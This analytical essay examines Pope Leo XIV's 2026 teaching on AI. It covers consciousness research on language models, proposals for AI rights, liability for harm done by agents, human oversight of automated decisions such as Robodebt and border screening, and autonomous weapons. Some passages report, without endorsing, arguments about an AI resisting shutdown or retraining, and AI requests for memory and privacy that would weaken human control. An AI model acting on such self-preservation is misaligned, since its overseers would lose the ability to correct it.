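But the same principle makes it harder to use n. 99 as a test of personhood. A newborn does not know from the inside what work or responsibility means, and a patient in a coma may feel neither joy nor pain, yet Catholic teaching holds that both are persons. Lacking these things therefore can't be enough to disqualify a machine. The Catholic reply is that the newborn and the patient belong to a kind of being whose nature is to have such a life, and that human dignity comes from creation in the image of God. This is consistent, but it relies on premises outside the list in n. 99 that many of the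 scientists in the room would not share.

Catholic tradition also recognizes beings that feel but are not persons, a category the speech leaves out. Aquinas thought that animals perceive and feel without being persons, and the Catechism says that making them suffer needlessly is contrary to human dignity. A machine that felt pain would be an exception to a sentence in n. 99, but that would not make it a person. It would be more like an animal, to which people owe some consideration, and would not clearly fit into either category of "tools, not persons."

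Some of the note's claims are about present systems, such as that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. Others are about any possible machine. The note says that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, partly because emotion involves the body. Since robots also have bodies, this must mean a living body, which brings the note's view close to that of some secular neuroscientists.

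### What researchers test

No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, so there is no simple test for whether a system is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead took several scientific theories, listed the features important to each, and looked for those features in AI systems. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a conscious mind has many specialised processes and a limited workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. A researcher can check whether a model's design includes something similar.

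The research group Rethink Priorities has since built a much larger version called the Digital Consciousness Model. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, the model scores systems against more than 200 indicators from 13 theories. Current language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot but far below human beings. These scores depend on how much weight each theory gets. If consciousness requires living tissue, a language model is not conscious, however many of the other indicators it shows.

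Asking a language model whether it has feelings is less informative than it sounds, because models learn from human writing about feelings and developers can train them to claim or deny having them. Early in 2026, thousands of AI agents posted on Moltbook, a social network for bots, and many seemed to debate their consciousness or invent religions. The researcher Ning Li then found that people had driven most of the viral stories.

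Other researchers have adapted tests from work on animals. A hermit crab that leaves its shell after an electric shock, but stays longer in a better shell, seems to weigh the pain against something it wants. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) gave language models a points game in which the highest-scoring choice carried a penalty described as painful. Some models gave up points once the described pain became intense enough. Unlike the crab, though, the models received only a description of pain, and they may have been imitating the people in their training data, who also avoid pain.

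Researchers therefore look inside the models as well. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a particular idea, such as text in capital letters. He then inserted that pattern into the model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted idea about 20% of the time. So its reports about itself sometimes depend on what is happening inside it and are not just imitation of human writing. But they are wrong or absent most of the time, and even accurate reports wouldn't show that the model feels anything, since a car's dashboard can report on the engine without feeling.

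In April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, published research on emotion-like representations that it believes cause changes in a model's behaviour. Tony Rost, director of The Harder Problem, notes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) that the team did not take this as evidence of real feeling. Olah (2026) was just as careful in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*. At the launch of the encyclical, which denies that AI experiences joy and pain, he said that his team had found states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". By "functionally" he means that the states affect a system in some of the ways emotions would, as when something like fear makes it more cautious. He added that he did not know what this meant and asked for "ongoing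 discernment", whereas Leo's quotation from n. 99 sounds more settled.

Anthropic also assesses the welfare of its models, meaning whether things could go well or badly for them. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, summarised in the Digital Minds Newsletter, included interviews before release. The model voiced discomfort about being a product and occasionally reported sadness about conversations ending, though it generally stayed calm when threatened with termination. Anthropic's researchers also observed "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between answers as if in distress, and found internal representations suggestive of panic, anxiety and frustration. This is better evidence than the interviews alone, because the internal activity matches the behaviour. But both come from a system trained on human descriptions of panic, and Anthropic was examining its own product.

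The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that such findings are the wrong kind of evidence. In *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, he argues that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation. People often explain this view by saying that a computer can simulate a storm without getting anyone wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculation really is a calculation, so the dispute depends on whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like arithmetic, which no experiment has settled.

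Many AI researchers consider the question open. Rost reports in The Regulatory Review that 582 of them, in one survey, gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. He also writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, so Leo is probably right about today's systems. Applied to future systems, n. 99 depends on a philosophy of mind that is respectable but unproved.

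Giving AI systems too little or too much protection could do serious harm. If they can suffer, people could mistreat millions of them. But the blogger J Bostock argues that models might ask for lasting memory, protection of their values and privacy for their thoughts, and that granting these requests would remove the means people use to control them. So even someone who takes AI welfare seriously has a reason not to rush into granting AI systems rights.

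### Who proposes rights for AI

Leo does not name the people who want rights or legal personhood for AI. Some are worried about victims, some about human safety and some about the AI systems themselves.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission never proposed it.

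The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems some legal rights could make people safer. They imagine an advanced AI system whose goals conflict with human goals and which has no protection against being shut down or retrained at any time. The system has a reason to resist first, and people who expect resistance have a reason to shut it down sooner. If the system could instead own property and make contracts that courts enforce, it could gain from trading with people year after year, and it would have something to lose by attacking them. The same reasoning applies to the repeated game between two AI developers.

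The argument requires the system to have goals that money or computing power would serve, but not to be conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) compares such a system to a company, which has no feelings but responds to fines. The commentary acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a fine changes a company's behaviour through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. An AI agent would have to respond to the penalty directly, and there is little evidence yet about whether it would.

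Owning property could also help a dangerous system accumulate power, and a company could copy an agent a million times and claim rights for every copy. The argument seems to apply only to a narrow range of systems. Nobody needs to bargain with a weak system, because it can be switched off, and a very powerful one would have little reason to respect a contract, because it could take what it wanted. Rights might improve safety for systems between these extremes, but it would be hard to know when a system had entered or left that range.

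Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have since proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation" to address a more practical problem, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter. They argue that when an agent causes harm, it may be harder to establish which AI caused it than who is liable. Agents can run for a few minutes, copy themselves and disappear, so a legal form that gives each one a fixed identity would be useful. But identification doesn't require personhood. A number plate, for example, links a car to its keeper without giving the car any rights.

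Philosophers such as Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think that AI systems might be or become conscious. For them, the first step may be something like animal welfare law, which protects animals without making them legal persons. Leo's warning about a faceless entity is a weak objection to a law that only forbids cruelty to machines, because such a law would not change who is liable.

Opponents of AI personhood include people with very different politics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose principles include "No AI Personhood" and "No Liability Shield". The Future of Life Institute promoted the declaration in March, seven months before it helped organise the meeting with Leo. Leo's warning about personhood does not cite the encyclical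 and may have come from the institute's campaign, though the idea was already common by then. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had called for a global ban on AI personhood in January.

The declaration's signatories also want developers not to design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". They seem to allow that someone could build such a system, whereas Leo tells the scientists that machines are not persons.

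### Laws that refuse it

Several American states have already passed laws in line with Leo's view that machines are not persons. Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers. Tennessee's bill passed the state Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights, but they stop judges from recognising such rights later.

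The sponsors of the earliest laws were more worried about legal rights for rivers and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. Washington State's bill covers AI along with weather and astronomical objects. Newer bills deal with AI directly, and their sponsors often draw the mistaken connection between minds and law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would do the same and would also prevent an AI system from being anyone's spouse.

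Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of the Ohio bill, defended his certainty with the doctrine that only human beings bear the image of God. He added that a talking donkey would still not be human. The Vatican bases human dignity on the same doctrine, but Leo's legal argument in the speech does not depend on it, because an atheist who has lost money to a malfunctioning AI agent has just as much interest in holding a human responsible.

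Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that none of the laws expires or provides for scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, after which the ban would lapse unless legislators renewed it. This seems a sensible way to separate the two claims, because a legislature can refuse personhood today to protect victims without deciding what all future machines will feel.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

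Companies have already tried to shift responsibility onto their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, the wrong advice about a bereavement fare. When he sought a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The argument would have been much stronger if the chatbot had been a legal person.

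In a hypothetical case with larger sums, an AI agent that manages deliveries sends a wrong instruction that shuts down another firm's factory, and that firm loses 10 million. If the agent is a legal person and the only one liable, the firm can collect no more than the agent owns. If the agent owns 50,000, the firm can recover only 0.5% of its loss and bears the other 9.95 million.

| Arrangement | The factory receives | Share of the loss |
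|---|---|---|
| The agent alone is liable and holds 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| The agent also has compulsory insurance, capped at 1 million | 1.05 million | 10.5% |
| The developer is liable and can afford to pay | 10 million | 100% |
| The developer is liable and must carry insurance for 10 million | 10 million, even if the developer is bankrupt | 100% |

William Carlton, a New York taxi owner, used a similar arrangement with ordinary companies. He divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of 10,000 dollars per taxi. When one of the taxis badly injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court ruled in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that the victim had not made a case for taking Carlton's personal assets. An AI developer could do this more easily, because setting up another agent costs far less than buying another taxi.

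Limited liability also affects what developers do before any accident. Suppose a safety test costs 1 million and would reduce the chance of the factory accident from 20% to 5%. For a developer who must pay for the whole loss, the test is worth doing because it cuts the expected cost by 1.5 million, from 2 million to 0.5 million. If the developer can lose only the 50,000 it put in the agent's account, the test saves it 15% of that, or 7,500, and it will probably skip the test. People who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

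Making developers liable restores the incentive, but a victim may struggle to prove a claim. The Vatican says that deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its result, and therefore hard to decide who is responsible. Strict liability removes part of this difficulty because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, impose a form of strict liability for defective software. But only individuals can claim under them, so the factory in the example could not.

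The developer is not always the right party to pay, either. If the delivery firm gave the agent access to the factory's systems against the developer's advice, the firm could have prevented the accident more cheaply. Leo leaves this question open in the speech, but in the 2025 note the Vatican holds that responsibility starts with those who develop and manage AI systems and extends to those who use them. A court could make each firm liable for the full amount and let them settle the shares between themselves, so that the factory would not have to wait for them to agree.

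Compulsory insurance makes sure that money is there. It can also encourage safety if the insurer can check whether an agent has been tested. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, it would charge 2 million to cover an untested agent and 0.5 million to cover a tested one, and the developer would pay for the test to get the lower price. If the insurer can't tell the two apart, it will charge the same for both and the incentive disappears. Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately. A thousand agents running on the same model might all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, and few insurers could pay a thousand claims of 10 million at once.

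Insurance therefore answers the part of Leo's objection about unpaid victims, provided the cover is large enough, without making the agent a person. It doesn't fully answer his worry about human responsibility, since an insurance company can be fairly impersonal too. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is a reasonable compromise for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim is paid quickly, and the insurer, which has money and lawyers, still has a reason to find out what went wrong.

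That may be enough for a factory owner. It is less likely to satisfy a mother whose child has been harmed by a chatbot, because she may want someone to explain what happened and change the product. The Vatican describes responsibility as care for others, "more than simply accounting for results achieved". If an insurer paid her promptly in return for her silence, she could learn less than she would have from a lawsuit.

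## The third consideration in civilian life: people reduced to data and decisions that must stay human

Leo XIV begins the third consideration by warning that someone "placed on a target list or entered into a border control database" risks becoming "a mere data point", in the English that Catholic Culture quotes. In Italian he speaks of a list of suspects, so both examples fit ordinary police work as well as war. He concludes that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". If a border officer turns a traveller away because a computer rated her a risk, she will want to know the reason and who can change the result, even if the software worked exactly as its designers intended.

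Keeping records about people is not wrong in itself, and Leo says only that there is a danger. A state without records could not pay pensions, and a child whose birth nobody registered may have trouble enrolling in school. The harm starts when an official treats the record as all there is to know about a person. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements, their data profiles", according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

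Leo supports this consideration with nn. 198–200 of the encyclical, which deal with force, but the civilian part of the argument rests on other paragraphs. In nn. 51, 94 and 112 he objects to measuring a person's worth by output or efficiency. In nn. 102, 103 and 105 he addresses systems that select among people while nobody is responsible for the selection, and in nn. 164 and 171 he addresses profiling and the right to challenge it. Together these paragraphs suggest that human dignity does not depend on anything a system can measure, so a score can be evidence about a person but never the whole truth about her. On this reading, someone must be able to consider what the score leaves out and must answer for the result. The person being scored must be able to reach whoever has that responsibility, because she is often the only one who knows what is missing.

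The appeal to dignity fits some systems better than others. A job centre that ranks unemployed people by their prospects and gives up on the lowest group comes close to measuring their worth by output. A border system that estimates the chance of smuggling doesn't measure anyone's worth, any more than a metal detector does, so Leo's objection to it has to rest mainly on responsibility and the right to challenge decisions.

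Leo says that people must never delegate certain decisions, but then asks only that these decisions stay under human oversight. Someone can delegate a decision and still oversee it, as a head teacher does when a deputy draws up the timetable. Leo could mean that an official must make the decision and may use a machine only for advice, or that the machine may decide as long as a person can understand, stop or reverse the result. The second reading fits the word "oversight" better, since people don't usually oversee decisions they make themselves.

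The phrase "life, freedom and the use of force" clearly covers an arrest or a refusal of entry, and less clearly a decision on a loan or a welfare payment. But Leo's concern is wider. The St. Louis Review reported that in May he said he had heard of algorithms that could keep people from medical care, jobs or protection because the data behind them were "tainted by prejudice and injustice".

### From a person to a decision

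A border database holds a few facts about each traveller, such as a name, a date of birth, a passport number and perhaps a fingerprint. The first mistakes happen when someone types these in. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. The form was badly worded. It asked which watch lists should *not* include her, and he answered as if it had asked the opposite, so the error involved no algorithm. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, while she was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. They soon released her and she flew home, but she could not return to the United States. For years the government refused to tell her whether she was on a list, and she had no other way to find out. She sued, and after a trial a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records in 2014.

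Next, a program turns the record into a score. It finds which facts went with which outcomes in past cases, then rates new people by how closely they resemble the people in those cases. The scores can be biased if the past outcomes reflect where officials chose to look. Suppose that 1% of travellers from each of two countries carry contraband, but officers search 5,000 people from the first country and only 1,000 from the second. They will find about 50 smugglers from the first country and 10 from the second. A program that counts smugglers but not searches will rate travellers from the first country as five times as risky. Removing nationality from the data may not help much, because a traveller's language, address or route can reveal it.

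Then a manager sets the threshold above which the system flags a traveller. This technical setting is also a moral judgement, because it fixes how many innocent people will miss a flight so that officers can catch one more smuggler. The manager may never meet a traveller, and the officer who stops one didn't choose the threshold, so each can honestly say that the decision was somebody else's. Leo worries about this situation in nn. 102, 103 and 105.

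Finally, the decision goes back into the record. The next officer sees that a colleague stopped this traveller before and takes that as a reason for suspicion. A right to challenge the decision does little good if the traveller can't also see the data and find out where it came from.

### When a system catches 99% of threats

Suppose 10 million people cross a border in a year and 100 of them are threats. A screening system that catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 threats and 99,999 other travellers. Officers would receive about 100,000 flags, and only about one in a thousand would be correct.

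Most of the alarms are false because threats are so rare. The 1% error rate applies to nearly 10 million innocent people, while the 99% success rate applies to only 100 threats. Many people would overlook this and expect 99 of every 100 alarms to be right. For even half of them to be right, the system would have to flag only about one innocent traveller in 100,000, instead of one in 100.

A flag is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a traveller is a threat from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. That justifies another question or a look inside a suitcase, but not detention or a note that stays on the traveller's record for years.

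The outcome then depends on the officers who review the flags:

| What the reviewers do | Innocent people still under suspicion | Threats still under suspicion | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every flag | 99,999 | 99 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Clear half of the innocent people and none of the threats | 50,000 | 99 | 1 in 506 |
| Clear 95% of the innocent people and, by mistake, 5% of the threats | 5,000 | 94 | 1 in 54 |

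In the last row, careful review spares about 95,000 people and misses about five more threats. This works only if the reviewers have information the system lacked, such as from talking to the traveller. An officer who looks at the same record and score will tend to make the same mistakes as the system.

Real systems can do better than this example, partly because they also look for people who are more common than terrorists, such as those with an outstanding arrest warrant. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger data, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six automated matches in 2018 and 2019. Human review at borders can therefore make a large difference, but most of the people the system picked out had done nothing to deserve it.

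### Three tests of oversight

Leo doesn't define "effective", "informed" or "responsible", but an outsider could test a real office for each. "Effective" could mean that someone has the power to stop the decision, "informed" that this person has the time and information to judge it, and "responsible" that a named person answers for it.

The tests overlap with official European advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, freedom to use her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

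Formal authority to change an automated decision may not be enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them. A better arrangement would include what the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. People also need to be able to intervene before a decision causes harm. If police arrest someone because of an automated match and release her after an officer has reviewed it, the oversight has worked,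 but she has still spent hours in a cell.

The time a reviewer has for each case is easy to measure. If an officer spends ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flags in the screening example, reviewing them all takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for ten full-time staff. If the agency hires only two, each flag gets about two minutes, though the agency can still claim that a human reviews every case. In its checklist, the EDPS therefore asks for a maximum workload per shift and for reviewers who have no other tasks while they review.

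Giving reviewers the right information is harder than giving them enough time, because a clear explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a computer's recommendation. They made significantly worse choices when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. A reviewer needs to know where the system is likely to fail, which she can't learn from a list of the factors behind a score.

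People can misapply the third test by holding the wrong person responsible. In 2018 an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had also faulted the company for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over. The person who answers for a decision should be someone who had the power and information to make it better, and that is often the manager who set the workload.

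### Robodebt

The automated Australian welfare scheme now known as Robodebt failed all three tests. The government used it between 2016 and 2019 to find people it believed it had overpaid. Centrelink, the social security agency, paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it evenly across the year, and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink.

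That works only for people with steady earnings. A woman might have no job for 13 fortnights and correctly claim benefits, then find work and earn 2,000 dollars in each of the remaining 13, or 26,000 in all. Averaging would assign her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The scheme would treat her as having hidden income and send her a debt notice.

Before the automation, staff investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its height, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week. It could do so because it made recipients prove that they did not owe the money, if necessary with payslips from several years earlier. People who had lost their payslips, or had moved and never received the letter, could end up with a debt simply because they had not disproved it.

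Centrelink's staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could, in theory, intervene. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review because internal policies and targets favoured quantity over accuracy.

Some people appealed, and from 2017 members of an independent tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither contested these rulings in court, where a judgment would have been public, nor changed its method. So a successful appeal helped one person while the department kept sending letters to others. The right to challenge a decision, which Leo defends, protects other people only if an organisation that loses has to correct its system.

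In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way had no legal basis, and the next year it promised to refund about 720 million Australian dollars to some 370,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". Robodebt did not use AI, and its calculation only involved dividing a number by 26. Very simple software can reduce people to mere data points if it runs on a large enough scale and the staff have reason not to question it.

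### How people review automated advice

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a computer's answer too readily. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

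People also ignore good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. The researchers trained models to predict performance from facts such as age, education and income. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that applicant performed well. Some professionals had no help. Others saw ratings from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told them which model they had.

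The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without any model, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that bias, but the generic model turned it into a bias against women, and the professionals did not stop this. The fair model did not remove their bias by nationality. They did not follow either model closely, however. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher than another, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

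They therefore failed to prevent discrimination and also lost much of the benefit of accurate advice. Only a few euros were at stake, and recruiters may take more care when filling a real job. But in later interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so discrimination might be worse with a real employer. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

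*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct them when doing so took extra effort. If an agency makes officers fill in a form to override a flag but not to confirm one, it should expect them to confirm too many.

Studies of how judges use risk tools have had mixed results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one study followed a pretrial risk tool 70% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of deference unless we know how often the judges would have agreed with the tool anyway. Another review, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), describes Megan Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The two reviews disagree about an experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling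 Chen (2019) gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. *Man and machine* reports that the score made people's predictions more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no improvement. Both report that the score affected black and white defendants differently.

An overseer's job is to tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice. On this evidence, people do that badly, though they do not simply obey the machine. The EDPS suggests remedies including a second reviewer for serious decisions, regular practice without the system, and deliberately planted errors. Planted errors would be especially useful in the screening example. An officer who reviews 40 flags a day would meet a real threat only about once in 25 working days, so her supervisors would have few other ways to tell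 whether she was still paying attention. If a system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, though, the EDPS advises against using it until someone has fixed it.

### Inconsistent officials

Human oversight could also make decisions worse. Officials often treat similar people very differently. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one immigration judge and a 5% chance with another. A fixed algorithm would give the same answer to the same file, and it might also be more accurate. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, from New York court records, that an algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. *Man and machine* cites an analysis of 22 observational studies that linked risk tools to slightly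 fewer imprisonments and less reoffending, although other reforms in the same places may partly explain this.

Someone in jail because she came before the wrong judge could reasonably ask why Leo wants to keep that judge in charge. This is a serious objection to reading the third consideration strictly, as requiring a person to make the decision.

But consistency is good only if the rule is good, and Robodebt applied a bad rule consistently. A bad rule in a national system can do more harm than a harsh judge because it reaches beyond one courtroom to everyone the system covers, and none of them can hope for a different judge. An algorithm also cannot consider facts missing from the file. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making good use of additional information, but many others did worse. An agency would therefore have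 to find out which of its officials improve on the score.

Another reply doesn't depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in European law, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An asylum seeker may want the official who rejects her claim to have listened to it, even if a program would have reached the same answer. This reply is closer to Leo's own concern, since a person can feel like a data point even when the decision about her is correct.

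The most promising arrangement probably uses algorithms and officials to check each other. An auditor can run an algorithm on the same file repeatedly, changing only the nationality, which nobody can do with a judge. The algorithm can also reveal that two officials treat similar cases differently. Officials can talk to people and notice what the record omits. The looser reading of the third consideration allows this, provided the officials have real power and enough time.

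### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but she can then usually demand that a human review her case. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could employ a clerk to approve every automated decision. The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how a company used their data to reach the result.

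Much police and border work comes under separate rules. In the passenger data case, the court required a person to review each automated match. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their screening criteria, partly because a reviewer might not be able to tell why such a system had matched a passenger. This reasoning is close to Leo's demand for informed oversight, and the court applied it to the kind of database he mentions.

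The AI Act of 2024 goes further and already bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. It treats many systems for border control, policing, hiring and welfare as high-risk, and requires companies to design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a weakness in this division of duties. The company providing a system must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the organisation using the system controls some causes of that bias, such as office conditions. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight.

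Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including border control, hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Without the amendment, the duties for border systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, almost three months before Leo's speech. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. That is a reasonable argument for delaying the paperwork, but agencies can keep using the systems in the meantime.

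The Act also makes some exceptions for border agencies. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. As passed in 2024, the Act also allowed until the end of 2030 for existing AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases to comply. Until then, a traveller who thinks one of these databases contains a mistake has to rely mainly on older rights to see her data and demand a correction, and authorities can restrict her access for security reasons.

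## The third consideration in war: autonomous weapons and the call to disarm AI

On war, Leo XIV asks for more than oversight. He says that AI must be "disarmed", and he encourages the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack human targets without further human intervention. In 1997 the Holy See, which represents the pope in international law, joined the treaty now under discussion in Geneva, so Leo was also stating the position of one of its parties.

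Leo's predecessor had asked for much the same thing. In the G7 speech that Leo cites, Francis urged the leaders to rethink lethal autonomous weapons and eventually ban them, beginning with a commitment to more human control. He said that a machine can choose among several options by fixed criteria or statistical inference, but he reserved the word "decide" for human beings because he thought that a decision also takes wisdom.

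### Judgement and calculation

Leo builds on this distinction in nn. 197–200 of the encyclical. He first argues that moral judgement is not a kind of calculation, and in n. 198 he discusses "artificial moral agents", machines that would supposedly make ethical decisions themselves.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a story in *Army of None* (2018) that helps explain the argument. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team's hiding place with some goats, and the soldiers realised she was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war, a person of any age who takes a direct part in the fighting can become a lawful target. None of the soldiers suggested shooting her. Scharre thinks a machine that followed the law exactly would have shot her.

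An engineer could add a rule against shooting small children, but somebody would have to think of the case first. A future system might handle even unforeseen cases well, as language models already do fairly often in conversation. Leo would probably reply that even a machine that always gave the right answer could not be responsible for it as a soldier is, who has to live with what he did and may have to defend it in court.

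The laws of war also leave room for judgement. An attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike that they expected to kill about 30 civilians or more, but this threshold only determined who had to make the decision.

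Leo then gives three criteria for judging the use of AI in war: a person must remain responsible, people must have time for judgement, and civilians must have protection. The need for time is easy to overlook, but it mattered in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both men on board. The battery's computer had misidentified the plane as an incoming missile. The operators had the authority to hold their fire, but only about a minute to decide whether to do so.

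Some defences must work even faster. A warship may have a few seconds to stop a missile, and for decades navies have used guns that do this automatically. If the criterion about time applied to these guns, sailors would die. A ban on weapons that select human targets would not cover the guns, since they fire at missiles.

Finally, Leo says that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, human beings must keep control of lethal force, and countries need a shared international framework. The first requirement supports the criterion of personal responsibility, because a court can't hold anyone to account for a strike if it can't find out who knew what. A good record would include the sensor data, the system's recommendation, who approved it and how long they took. It would not fully explain why a neural network made the recommendation, so an investigator might establish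 who was careless without finding out what went wrong inside the software.

### Lavender

The best-known test case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. The military denied this, telling *The Guardian* that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict who was one, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

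| Leo's standard | What the officers said | What the military said |
|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | One called himself a "stamp of approval" | Analysts must examine each target independently |
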